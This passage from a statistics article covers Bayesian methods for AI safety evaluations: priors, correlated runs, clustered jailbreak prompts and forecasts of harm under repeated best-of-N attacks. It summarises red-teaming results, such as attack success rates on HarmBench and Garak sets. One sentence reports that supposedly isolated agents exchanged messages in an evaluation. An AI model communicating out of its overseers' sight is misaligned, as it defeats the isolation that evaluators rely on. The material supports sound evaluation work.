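Whatever prior the evaluator finally uses, readers also need the posterior under the original prior. In the main example, the probability of exceeding a 5% limit is 33% in the first row of the table and 93% in the last. A reader who sees only one of those numbers cannot know that the decision depends on the prior.

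### Does changing the prior use the data twice?

Bayes' rule requires a prior that does not depend on the data. An evaluator who picks a new prior because of the counts and then updates it with the same counts has used them twice. The resulting interval does not reflect that different counts would have led to a different prior.

Some statisticians see no need to check a prior that honestly expresses someone's beliefs. Evans and Moshonov accept that this person may keep the prior even if it conflicts with the data, but they think the conflict is worth knowing about, particularly when other people will use the results. Other people normally do use the results of safety evaluations, and the developer, a regulator and the public may all start from different beliefs.

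Nott, Seah and colleagues reply that the right response depends on the cause. If a conflict reveals that someone misreported the earlier data behind the prior, nobody would object to a new prior based on the corrected data. They also see little difference between revising a prior after a failed check and revising a likelihood after one, which statisticians do all the time. When no such error turns up, they favor choosing from a list of weaker priors fixed in advance. The choice still depends on the data, but much less than if the evaluator had fitted the prior to them.

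In the main example, the error from this limited double use is rare and small. If Beta(1, 99) is right, the evaluator abandons it in only 3% of evaluations. With five harmful answers, the replacement Beta(1, 50) then gives an estimate of 4.0% instead of the correct 3.0%. If the prior is wrong and the true rate is 8%, keeping it typically gives an estimate of about 4.5%. A safety evaluator can reasonably accept the overestimate to avoid the larger underestimate.

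The objection is much more serious when the new prior is stronger than the old one, as in the earlier example of a switch from a uniform prior to Beta(1, 99) after 100 clean runs. The Evans–Moshonov test cannot be used to excuse that switch, because it never finds a conflict with a uniform prior when the number of runs is fixed. The divergence test can be, because its result in this example is 0.02, so an evaluator who uses it should decide beforehand to replace the prior only with a weaker one.

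Evaluators can avoid the objection by allowing for a bad prior from the start, as in the robust mixture priors described earlier. With a weight of 90% on Beta(1, 99) and 10% on the uniform prior, eight harmful answers in 100 runs raise the weight of the uniform part to 38% and give a posterior mean of 6.1%. The evaluator chooses the prior before the runs and updates it once, so the data are used only once.

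## Differences between prompts and the effective number of runs

No prior can correct a likelihood based on the wrong number of runs. A common mistake of this kind is to pool the runs of all prompts and treat them as independent. If an evaluator runs each of 100 prompts 50 times, a binomial likelihood for all 5,000 runs gives a very narrow interval. That interval is far too narrow for some questions and too wide for others.

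### Why pooled runs are dependent

Suppose a model refuses half of all harmful prompts on 99% of runs and the other half on 61%, for an average refusal rate of 80%. Runs of the same prompt are independent given that prompt's refusal rate. An evaluator picks a prompt at random without knowing which half it comes from, so the first run has an 80% chance of refusal. If the model answers instead, there is a 97.5% probability that the prompt comes from the half with the lower refusal rate, and the chance of refusal on the second run falls to 62%. A new prompt picked at random would still have an 80% chance of refusal. A second run of the same prompt therefore adds less information about the average refusal rate than a run of a new prompt.

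When a benchmark has $M$ prompts drawn independently from a large population of requests, with $N$ runs each, the variance of its mean depends on the variance between prompts and the variance within them. The between-prompt variance $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the per-prompt rates $\theta$ in that population. The within-prompt variance $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $\theta(1-\theta)$, where $\theta(1-\theta)$ is the variance of a single run on a prompt with known rate $\theta$.

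For a prompt with rate $\theta$, the observed share over $N$ runs has variance $\theta(1-\theta)/N$, which averages $\sigma_w^2/N$ over the population. The rate itself varies by $\sigma_b^2$ from one drawn prompt to the next, and the law of total variance adds the two. Averaging over $M$ independent prompts divides the sum by $M$:

$$\text{Var}(\text{benchmark mean}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{MN}$$

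More runs per prompt reduce only the second term. In the example, $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.036 and $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.124. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points for one run per prompt and 2.0 for 50, and more runs cannot bring it below 1.9.

The first term drops out when the evaluator is only interested in the prompts tested, for example to check whether an update changed a model's behavior on a fixed set of 100 prompts. The choice of prompts then adds no random error, and the variance is $\sigma_w^2/(MN)$. The independent per-prompt posteriors of Longjohn and colleagues apply to this narrower case. With a hierarchical prior, the evaluator can report either the average of the 100 rates, for the fixed set, or the mean of the distribution they are drawn from, for the wider population of prompts.

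### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation is the between-prompt share of the total variance:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

It is also the correlation between two runs of the same randomly drawn prompt. It is 0 if all prompts have the same rate, and 1 if each prompt always gives the same outcome. The denominator equals $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average rate, so the variance formula becomes

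$$\text{Var}(\text{benchmark mean}) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{MN}\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]$$

The fraction is the variance for $MN$ independent runs. The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which pooling understates the variance. Dividing $MN$ by the design effect gives the effective number of runs.

For 100 prompts with 50 runs each and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.8 = 40.2$. The 5,000 runs therefore give as much information about the population average as about 124 independent runs ($5{,}000/40.2$). One run per prompt would give 100 independent runs, so the other 4,900 add only about 24. Even an unlimited number of runs per prompt would add only 25, because the effective number cannot exceed $M/\rho = 100/0.8 = 125$.

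If the average refusal rate is 90%, the same data give these results:

| Target | Standard error | 95% margin | Worth in independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 100 prompts | 0.19 points | ±0.4 points | 25,000 |
| None (runs pooled as if independent) | 0.42 points | ±0.8 points | 5,000 |
| Further requests of the same kind | 2.7 points | ±5.3 points | 124 |

The pooled interval is wrong for both targets. For the fixed benchmark, the effective number of runs is larger than the actual number, because running every prompt equally often removed the largest source of variation.

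A rough correction for the wider target is to divide the counts by the design effect before adding them to the prior. With 4,500 refusals in 5,000 runs and a uniform prior, the posterior becomes Beta(113, 13.4), with a 95% credible interval from about 83% to 94%. Pooling the runs would have given an interval of 89% to 91%. The effective number of runs applies only to averages over prompts, so for the rate on a single prompt, 50 conditionally independent runs still count as 50.

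### Estimating the correlation

Evaluators can estimate both variances from the observed shares $\hat p_m$, as long as each prompt has at least two runs:

$$\hat\sigma_w^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{N}{N-1}\,\hat p_m(1-\hat p_m), \qquad \hat\sigma_b^2 = s^2(\hat p) - \frac{\hat\sigma_w^2}{N}$$

Here $s^2(\hat p)$ is the sample variance of the shares. The subtraction is necessary because the shares vary more than the true rates. Suppose that, with five runs per prompt, a model refuses 80 prompts in all five runs, 10 in four runs, and 10 in none. The within-prompt variance is 0.02, the between-prompt variance is 0.087, and the correlation is 0.81. The 500 runs are equivalent to about 118 independent runs.

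When no run produces harm, both estimates are zero and the correlation is undefined. This matters in safety evaluations because the upper bound on harm then depends on the correlation the evaluator assumes. After 5,000 clean runs on 100 prompts, a uniform prior on a single pooled harm rate gives a 95% upper bound of 0.06%. But if every prompt either always or never produces harm, the 49 repeat runs of each prompt add no information, and the bound on the share of harmful prompts is 2.9%. These bounds differ by a factor of almost 50, and the counts cannot show which one applies.

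A prior on the concentration of the per-prompt rates is also a prior on the correlation between runs of the same prompt, because rates that follow a beta distribution with concentration $\kappa$ have $\rho = 1/(\kappa+1)$. The uniform distribution gives a correlation of 0.33, Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives 0.5, and Beta(0.1, 0.1) gives 0.83. Pilditch's default prior on $\kappa$ has a mean of 20, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05, and it puts only 0.2% probability on correlations above 0.59. With many prompts the data can outweigh this prior, but with few the interval for the population average will be too narrow if outcomes are strongly clustered.

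### A measured ceiling on repetition

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems to find out how much repetition helps in practice. They ran each model five times per problem with each of two prompt templates, for a total of 15,840 runs. An online judge executed every program and accepted or rejected it.

Their main measure is a ceiling, the variance with one run per problem divided by the variance with unlimited runs:

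$$1 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} = \frac{1}{\rho}$$

With the more detailed template, the median correlation was 0.74 (range 0.59 to 0.95), and the median ceiling on the effective number of runs was 1.34 (range 1.05 to 1.71). Unlimited repetition could therefore narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. These figures exclude two models that did not run under consistent settings. Pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in the ranking.

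These measurements are of code rather than refusal, and were made at a temperature of 0.3. Zhou and colleagues warn that a higher temperature or more problems of medium difficulty would raise the ceiling. On average, 80% of their problems had the same result in all five runs, which is close to the 76% to 87% that Larsen found for harmful prompts at temperature 1.0. But similar agreement does not imply a similar correlation. Under a beta distribution, 81% agreement over five runs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8 if the model refuses half of all runs, and only 0.5 if it refuses 90%, so evaluators of refusal need to measure the correlation in their own runs.

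Two or three runs per prompt are enough for a rough estimate of the correlation. When Zhou and colleagues estimated it from two runs on half of the problems and compared the result with the correlation on the other half, the average error was about 0.1. Using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.08, because the two halves contained different problems.

How to divide a budget depends on what a new prompt costs. If writing and checking one prompt costs $c_p$ and one run costs $c_r$, the variance is lowest at

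$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_r}}$$

runs per prompt. With a correlation of 0.8, this gives five runs if a new prompt costs as much as 100 runs. If new prompts are free, one run each is best for the average, although it gives no way to estimate the correlation and little information about any single prompt.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to remove within-prompt variance, because this changes the model's behavior and can increase the variance between prompts. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts at normal temperature, the between-prompt variance is 1/12. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0, so the variance triples to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also change the average, since a harm that occurs on 30%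 of ordinary runs may never appear at temperature zero.

For agent evaluations, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the intraclass correlation next to accuracy to show how consistent the agent is. They advise trusting a gain in accuracy from replacing a component of a larger system only if the correlation also improves. The correlation can mislead when the tasks have similar rates. A model that refuses each prompt on 99% of runs has a correlation of zero, although its behavior hardly varies. If it refused half of the prompts 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, the correlation would be 0.96 with the same variation from run to run. Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting the within-prompt variance, which is the better measure of consistency.

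### Prompts built around the same weakness

The formulas so far assume that the prompts themselves are independent draws. Benchmark designers often write several prompts around one weakness, such as a role-play frame or a particular encoding. If the model has the weakness, it tends to fail on all of them. With $G$ equally large groups, the variance has a third term:

$$\text{Var}(\text{benchmark mean}) = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{MN}$$

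Here $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance between groups and $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between prompts within a group. Adding rewordings of the same ideas reduces the second and third terms but leaves the first unchanged.

Miller's clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, allow for such groups without a full model of the rates. The ordinary squared standard error counts each prompt's deviation from the mean separately. The clustered version adds the products of deviations for every pair of prompts in the same group:

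$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\sum_{\substack{j \in c \\ j \neq i}} (s_i - \bar s)(s_j - \bar s)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on prompt $i$, $\bar s$ is the mean over all prompts, and $c$ runs over the groups. If the scores within groups are unrelated, the products tend to cancel and the standard error hardly changes, but if they tend to be high or low together, the products add up and the standard error grows.

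Suppose 100 prompts form 20 groups of five, and a model gives harmful help on every prompt in one group and on no others. The mean harm rate is 5%. The ordinary standard error is 2.2 percentage points, but the clustered standard error is 4.9 points, almost exactly what 20 independent prompts would give. On real data, Miller found that clustered errors were 1.1 times as large as ordinary ones for one reading test and 3.05 times as large for another. The ratio was 1.88 for a mathematics test with the same questions in several languages.

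The method needs enough groups. With only a few, the normal approximation behind it fails, as in the clustered simulation by Bowyer and colleagues. When no run produces harm, the clustered standard error is zero, like the ordinary one. The evaluator also has to know which runs belong to the same group. In logs of real conversations, a group may be all the conversations from one user. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how people react when deployed models refuse them, clusters conversations by user where the logs identify users, and otherwise clusters conversations whose opening prompts are nearly identical.

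### Finding the groups from the text

Where nobody has labelled the groups, an evaluator can try to infer them. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts have similar embeddings. They first check whether a benchmark's prompts form clusters at all. The Hopkins statistic compares two sets of distances. For random points in the embedding space, $u_i$ is the distance to the nearest prompt. For a random sample of prompts, $w_i$ is the distance to the nearest other prompt. The statistic is

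$$H = \frac{\sum u_i}{\sum u_i + \sum w_i}$$

The clustering statistic is about 0.5 for randomly scattered prompts and approaches 1 for tightly clustered ones. Llewellyn and colleagues report values of 0.61 to 0.66 for three parts of HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Four prompt sets from Garak, a tool that scans models for vulnerabilities, had values between 0.73 and 0.88.

The HarmBench values are weak evidence of dependence. Real texts probably never fill an embedding space evenly, so almost any set of prompts should score above 0.5, and all 15 sets in the study did, including ordinary mathematics questions. The statistic also measures similarity in wording, not in outcomes. "How do I kill a Python process?" resembles both programming questions and requests for violence, but a model may treat those two kinds of prompt very differently.

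Llewellyn and colleagues' hierarchical model therefore uses the outcomes as well. It treats the number of clusters $S$ as unknown, with a broad prior centered on about half the number of prompts. For each value of $S$, a standard algorithm splits the embeddings into that many clusters. All prompts in cluster $k$ share one success rate $p_k$ with a Beta(1, 1) prior, so the cluster's total counts determine the posterior for $p_k$. The model then weights each value of $S$ by how probable it makes the observed counts, and reports the average of the cluster rates.

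A method that accounts for clusters of prompts was tested on the four Garak sets with two small open models, Pythia 2.8B and Mamba 2.8B, and 25 runs per prompt. It reduced the error in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4% to 73% compared with methods that ignored the clusters. The number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the number of independent samples.

The estimates themselves also changed, most clearly for a set of 58 prompts that try to make the model print control codes for a computer terminal:

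| Method | Mamba success rate of the attack | Pythia success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 31% (22% to 40%) | 21% (13% to 28%) |
| Clusters from embeddings | 26% (24% to 28%) | 24% (24% to 24%) |
| Clusters labelled by people | 20% (20% to 20%) | 23% (23% to 24%) |

Mamba's plain average is ten points above Pythia's. The gap shrinks to two points with the inferred clusters and changes sign with the human ones.

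Part of this change arises because the model estimates a different quantity. It gives every cluster the same weight, so a group of near-copies counts as much as a single distinct prompt. If a benchmark has 90 near-copies of one prompt that never produce harm and ten distinct prompts with a harm rate of 30%, the average over prompts is 3%, but the average over the 11 clusters is 27%. Equal weights make sense if each weakness is equally important and the number of copies is an accident of how the designers worked, but they make less sense if the copies reflect what users often ask.

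The method's intervals are narrower than the plain ones, although the method gives a smaller number of independent samples. They cover only the average rate of the clusters in the benchmark and leave out the variation that new clusters would add. An evaluator who wants to generalize to new weaknesses has to add a common distribution for the cluster rates and report its mean.

### From one run to many

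Differences between prompts also determine how quickly harm appears when someone repeats a request. Suppose the average harm rate is 1%. If every prompt has this rate, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 runs of a randomly chosen prompt is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If one prompt in 100 always produces harm and the others never do, the chance is 1%, and more runs will not raise it. Running every prompt once could not distinguish the two cases, since one harmful answer in 100 would be unsurprising in either.

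If the per-prompt harm rates follow Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$), the chance of at least one harmful answer in $N$ runs of a random prompt has an exact formula. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give it together with an approximation for large $N$:

$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \;\approx\; 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

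All the distributions in this table have an average harm rate of 1%:

| Per-prompt harm rates | Intraclass correlation | Harm within 100 runs | Harm within 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exactly 1% | 0 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.01 | 50% | 91% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.09 | 22% | 37% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 0.5 | 5% | 7% |
| One prompt in 100 always harmful | 1 | 1% | 1% |

If the evaluator instead drew a new prompt for each of the 100 runs, the chance of harm would be 63% in every row.

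When all prompts have the same harm rate, the share that have not yet produced harm falls exponentially with the number of runs, $N$. If harm rates follow a beta distribution, this share falls only as a power of $N$. The prompts that have produced no harm after $N$ runs are mostly those with harm rates below about $1/N$, which make up roughly $N^{-\alpha}$ of the beta distribution. With $\alpha = 0.1$, ten times as many runs reduce the share without harm by only about a fifth. Long-run forecasts therefore depend on how many prompts have very low harm rates, and short evaluations provide little information about that number.

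### Forecasts compared with later runs

Feng and colleagues tested such forecasts on 159 HarmBench requests. For each of 12 combinations of attack method, target model and judge, they made 10,000 attempts per request, each with a new variant of the wording. They then used only 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would yield harm at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Their estimator first finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most probable. It then extrapolates from $A_n$, the share of requests that yielded harm within the first $n$ attempts:

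$$\hat A_N = 1 - (1 - A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

If 60% of requests have produced harm within 100 attempts and $\hat\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.1^{0.4}$, or 84%. If $\alpha$ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the forecast ranges from 80% to 87%.

The average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that inserts each request's observed share of harmful responses, $\hat\theta$, into $1-(1-\hat\theta)^N$. In one case with GPT-4.1 mini, the simpler method predicted 77%, Feng and colleagues' estimator predicted 89%, and the observed figure was 93%. The simpler method fails because it assigns a harm rate of zero to every request that produced no harmful response in 100 attempts, and so predicts that the request will never produce one.

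A separate uniform prior on each request would err in the opposite direction. After 100 clean attempts, it gives a 90% chance of at least one harmful response in the next 900. The Beta(0.37, 2.14) distribution that Feng and colleagues fitted in the GPT-4.1 mini case gives 57%. This fitted distribution acts as a hierarchical prior learned from the other requests, though their method leaves out the uncertainty in its parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, unless the evaluator adds an interval.

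Many requests with few attempts each work best for estimating $\alpha$. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

The test gives little evidence about models that almost never give harmful help, because in every combination at least 72% of requests had yielded harm by 1,000 attempts. Most of the errors were underestimates. The beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, and Feng and colleagues attribute the failures partly to too many requests with rates near 0 or 1.

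The beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually yield harm. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest a variant in which a share $\pi$ of requests has a harm rate of exactly zero, so that the forecast levels off at $1-\pi$. The choice between the two models can affect the forecast more than sampling error does. Suppose that 40% of requests yield harm within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The plain forecast for 10,000 attempts is 76%, but if half of the requests can never yield harm, the true figure cannot exceed 50%. A hundred attempts per request give little direct evidence of whether some requests have a harm rate of zero, because a request with a harm rate of one in 10,000 has a 99% chance of yielding no harm in that many attempts.

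Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast what happens when users send many different prompts, in which case the highest per-prompt rates matter most. They transform each rate $\theta$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln\theta)$. Drawing on extreme value theory, the study of maxima, they assume that for the highest scores the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score decreases linearly with that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to higher scores. Under this assumption, $-\ln Q(n)$ is a power of $n$, where $Q(n)$ is the rate that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds.

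For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has a harm rate above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a rate above 1%. The values of $-\ln Q$ are 6.9 and 4.6, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln Q$ by two thirds. The next two values are 3.1 and 2.0, so the evaluator would expect one prompt in 10,000 to have a harm rate above 4.6%, and one in 100,000 to have a rate above 13%.

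Jones and colleagues used the ten highest scores from a set of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In their main test, the rate was the probability of one specific harmful text, which they computed from the model's token probabilities without sampling. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the observed value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

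A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku is closer to an ordinary evaluation, because its rates come from at least 100 sampled replies per prompt. The average logarithmic error was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest rate would exceed 50%. But the rates in this test were much higher, which leaves less room for large errors on a logarithmic scale.

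The line is based on only ten prompts, so a different sample can change the forecast considerably, and Jones and colleagues give no interval for it. They also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. An attacker who changes requests in response to the model's refusals would violate that assumption.

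## Runs that share a cause and sampling that depends on earlier results

The formulas for clustered prompts still treat runs of the same prompt as independent given that prompt's rate. This assumption fails when something other than the rate affects several runs at once. Such a shared cause can make the posterior too narrow, because the evaluator counts the same evidence more than once. It can also shift the posterior away from the rate the evaluator meant to estimate, as a judge's systematic errors do.

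### Common sources of dependence

| Shared cause | Effect on the posterior | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored reply served again | Too narrow | Provider's identifier for each generation, response times |
| Fixed random seed | Too narrow | Seed logged with every run |
| Temperature zero | Too narrow, and shifted to the rate under greedy decoding | Sampling settings logged with every run |
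| Requests processed together on a server | Usually slightly too narrow | Request times, batch identifiers, repeats at other hours |
| Model or filter changed midway | Shifted | Version identifiers, timestamps, control prompts interleaved with the others |
| Live web content | Too narrow, and shifted if pages change for good | Saved pages with retrieval times |
| History or memory carried between attempts | Too narrow, shifted or both | Full context at the start of each attempt |

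Of the causes that runs can share, cached replies can make the posterior too narrow by the largest amount. Suppose an evaluator sends one prompt 50 times, and the software returns the first reply, a refusal, every time. With a uniform prior, the posterior would be Beta(51, 1), which puts 95% probability on a refusal rate above 94%. The single real draw supports only Beta(2, 1), which puts 95% probability on a rate above 22%. Identical replies suggest caching but don't prove it, since short refusals often repeat word for word even when each is a fresh draw. Prompt caching, which many providers offer, is harmless here because it reuses only the computation on the prompt, and the model still samples new tokens for each reply.

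A server usually processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can slightly change the results of floating-point arithmetic. At temperature zero, these differences can be the only reason replies vary. Runs sent in one burst may then agree more than runs spread over a week. At ordinary temperatures, the random choice of tokens probably causes much more of the variation.

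A new version identifier indicates a new model, but a provider can change a filter without changing the identifier. To detect such a change, the evaluator can repeat a few control prompts throughout the evaluation and check whether their refusal rates shift.

Kher and colleagues ran web-search agents on live search results, which evaluators don't control. If a page that contains the answer goes offline for an hour, every run in that hour can fail for the same reason. The paper's binomial model has no term for these shared failures. Serving all runs from a saved copy of the web would remove the problem, but the result would then apply only to that copy.

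When a model keeps its conversation history or memory between attempts, each attempt can depend on the one before. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the time after a refusal but only 45% of the time after an answer. In the long run it refuses 90% of attempts, and neighboring attempts have a correlation of 0.5. As a result, 60 attempts estimate the long-run rate about as precisely as 20 independent ones would. The estimate may also be wrong for the refusal rate in a fresh conversation, which can differ from the long-run rate. Using separate sessions does not guarantee isolation. METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an evaluation had exchanged messages.

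### Exchangeability and a drifting refusal rate

Runs are exchangeable if every ordering of the same outcomes has the same probability. For any rearrangement $\pi$ of the run numbers,

$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_N) = p(y_{\pi(1)}, \ldots, y_{\pi(N)})$$

This is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally probable that a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time or 75% of the time. The probability of a refusal followed by an answer is

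$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95 \times 0.05) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 \times 0.25) = 11.75\%$$

An answer followed by a refusal has the same probability as a refusal followed by an answer, so the two runs are exchangeable. They are not independent, because each run has an 85% chance of refusal, and independence would make the probability of either order $0.85 \times 0.15 = 12.75\%$.

Now suppose the refusal rate drops from 95% to 75% between the two runs. A refusal followed by an answer has probability $0.95 \times 0.25$, or 23.75%, while the reverse order has probability $0.05 \times 0.75$, or 3.75%. The order now matters, so exchangeability fails, even though the two outcomes are independent given the two rates.

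If the drop comes halfway through 100 runs, the evaluator can expect about 85 refusals. A uniform prior then gives a 95% credible interval of roughly 77% to 91%, which excludes both the old rate of 95% and the new rate of 75%. The interval is reasonable for the average over the session, but a user who sends the prompt tomorrow will face the 75% rate. The evaluator could detect the drop by checking the order of the outcomes. If there were 48 refusals in the first 50 runs and 37 in the last 50, a constant rate would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 evaluations.

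The beta-binomial update relies on a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which shows that an exchangeable sequence that could go on forever behaves like independent draws with one unknown rate. Exchangeability does not guarantee this for draws from a finite pool. If an evaluator draws without replacement from 20 stored replies, two of them harmful, the draws are exchangeable because all orders are equally probable, but drawing a harmful reply first lowers the chance that the next is harmful from 2/20 to 1/19. Kher and colleagues tested their sampling method on stored pools of this kind, with at least 100 replies per prompt for JailbreakBench and 20 per task for the agents. Using stored replies saved money, but the tests provide little evidence of how well the method works when a system changes during the evaluation.

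In a benchmark, drift can also be mistaken for a difference between prompts if the evaluator finishes all runs of one prompt before starting the next. Pilditch lists exchangeability within each group of prompts and a random order of presentation as the conditions for using optstop. The evaluation software that optstop plugs into can shuffle the prompts, but does not by default. Shuffling spreads the effect of drift over all prompts but does not remove it.

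### Tests of run order

If every prompt has $k$ runs, Cochran's Q tests whether the success rate differs between the first run, the second run and so on. Let $C_j$ be the number of refusals in run $j$ over all prompts, $R_i$ the number of refusals on prompt $i$, and $T$ the total:

$$Q = \frac{(k-1)\left(k\sum_j C_j^2 - T^2\right)}{kT - \sum_i R_i^2}$$

If run numbers make no difference, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. With two runs per prompt, $Q$ depends only on the prompts whose outcome changed. Suppose an evaluator sends the same 100 prompts on Monday and Friday. Fifteen change from refusal to answer and three from answer to refusal, so $Q = (15-3)^2/18 = 8.0$. A stable system would produce a value at least this large about once in 200 such comparisons. The test has little power when a model refuses almost every prompt, because few outcomes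 change.

Zhou and colleagues applied Cochran's Q test to their five runs per programming problem. Success rates for the five run numbers differed by at most 0.8 percentage points with the more detailed prompt template and 1.4 with the shorter one. Q summed over the 14 models with consistent settings gave p-values of 0.90 and 0.56, respectively, and no individual model had a p-value below 0.05.

They also checked whether neighboring runs agreed more often than distant ones, as they would if a shared cause lasted only a short time. Among the 537 cases with mixed outcomes, runs with adjacent numbers agreed 49.7% of the time and other pairs 51.9%, a difference in the opposite direction (p = 0.09).

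These results are weaker evidence of independence than they look. The run numbers were only labels on requests in a single batch job, and the provider could process those requests in any order. As Zhou and colleagues point out, neither check can detect drift over the hours that a job takes. The checks also cannot detect caching, where the provider returns one stored reply for all five runs, because the result is then unanimous. Caching would push the intraclass correlation toward 1. Only Qwen-Turbo came close, at 0.95, and it may simply be very consistent when sampled at a temperature of 0.3.

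They advise timestamping the requests or interleaving them deliberately. An evaluator can send every prompt once in random order, then every prompt again, and so on, waiting for each round to finish before starting the next. The round number then corresponds to a time, so Cochran's Q becomes a valid test for drift.

### When the stopping rule drops out

So far the number of runs has mostly been fixed in advance, but evaluators often watch the results and stop when they have seen enough. According to the stopping rule principle, a Bayesian can use the same posterior either way. Suppose that an evaluation with $x$ harmful answers ended after $n$ runs, and let $s_i$ be the probability, given the outcomes up to run $i$, that the evaluator stops there. The probability of the complete record is

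$$p(\text{record} \mid \theta) = \theta^x(1-\theta)^{n-x} \times s_n \prod_{i=1}^{n-1}(1-s_i)$$

The factors with $s_i$ do not contain $\theta$, so they cancel when we apply Bayes' theorem. This is why we earlier got the same posterior from one harmful answer in a planned 100 runs as from a first harmful answer on run 100. The same argument applies to a rule that uses past results to choose the next prompt.

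The cancellation requires the likelihood to be right, so the principle does not protect against drift or shared causes. The decision to stop must also depend on the rate only through the recorded outcomes. An evaluator who stops because the transcripts show the model coming close to harmful answers, but records only "refused" or "harmful", is using information that the likelihood leaves out. Finally, the record must be complete. If a developer runs five evaluations and publishes only the one that stopped with the best result, the posterior from that evaluation alone is misleading.

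Finally, the prior must not depend on the stopping rule, and Jeffreys's rule breaks this condition because it derives the prior from the sampling plan. It gives Beta(0.5, 0.5) for 100 planned runs, and a density proportional to $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$ for a plan that stops at the first harmful answer. If the first harmful answer comes on run 100, the posterior mean is 1.5% under the first prior and 1.0% under the second, although the outcomes are identical. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) warns that several standard default priors for Bayesian tests comparing two hypotheses also depend on the stopping time.

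### Choosing which prompt to run next

Running every prompt equally often wastes runs on prompts whose behavior is already clear. The sequential method of Kher and colleagues aims at the threshold count, the number of prompts whose refusal rate exceeds a level such as 95%. Let $\gamma$ be the posterior probability that a given prompt exceeds the threshold. That prompt contributes $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ to the variance of the count, and the method estimates how much one more run would reduce this:

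$$\text{expected gain} = \gamma(1-\gamma) - \big[\tilde\theta\,\gamma_1(1-\gamma_1) + (1-\tilde\theta)\,\gamma_0(1-\gamma_0)\big]$$

Here $\gamma_1$ is the probability after one more refusal, $\gamma_0$ is the probability after one more answer, and $\tilde\theta$ is a guess at the refusal rate. The greedy version uses the posterior mean for $\tilde\theta$, while Thompson sampling draws $\tilde\theta$ at random from the posterior, so it explores more. The method runs the prompt with the largest expected gain, updates the posterior and repeats.

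Suppose a model has refused a prompt in ten out of ten runs. Under a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the probability that its refusal rate exceeds 95% is 0.695. Another refusal would raise this probability to 0.717, and an answer would lower it to 0.223. The expected gain from another run is 0.011. For a prompt that the model refused in five of ten runs, the probability is already close to zero, so another run has almost no expected gain. The method therefore assigns further runs to the first prompt rather than the second.

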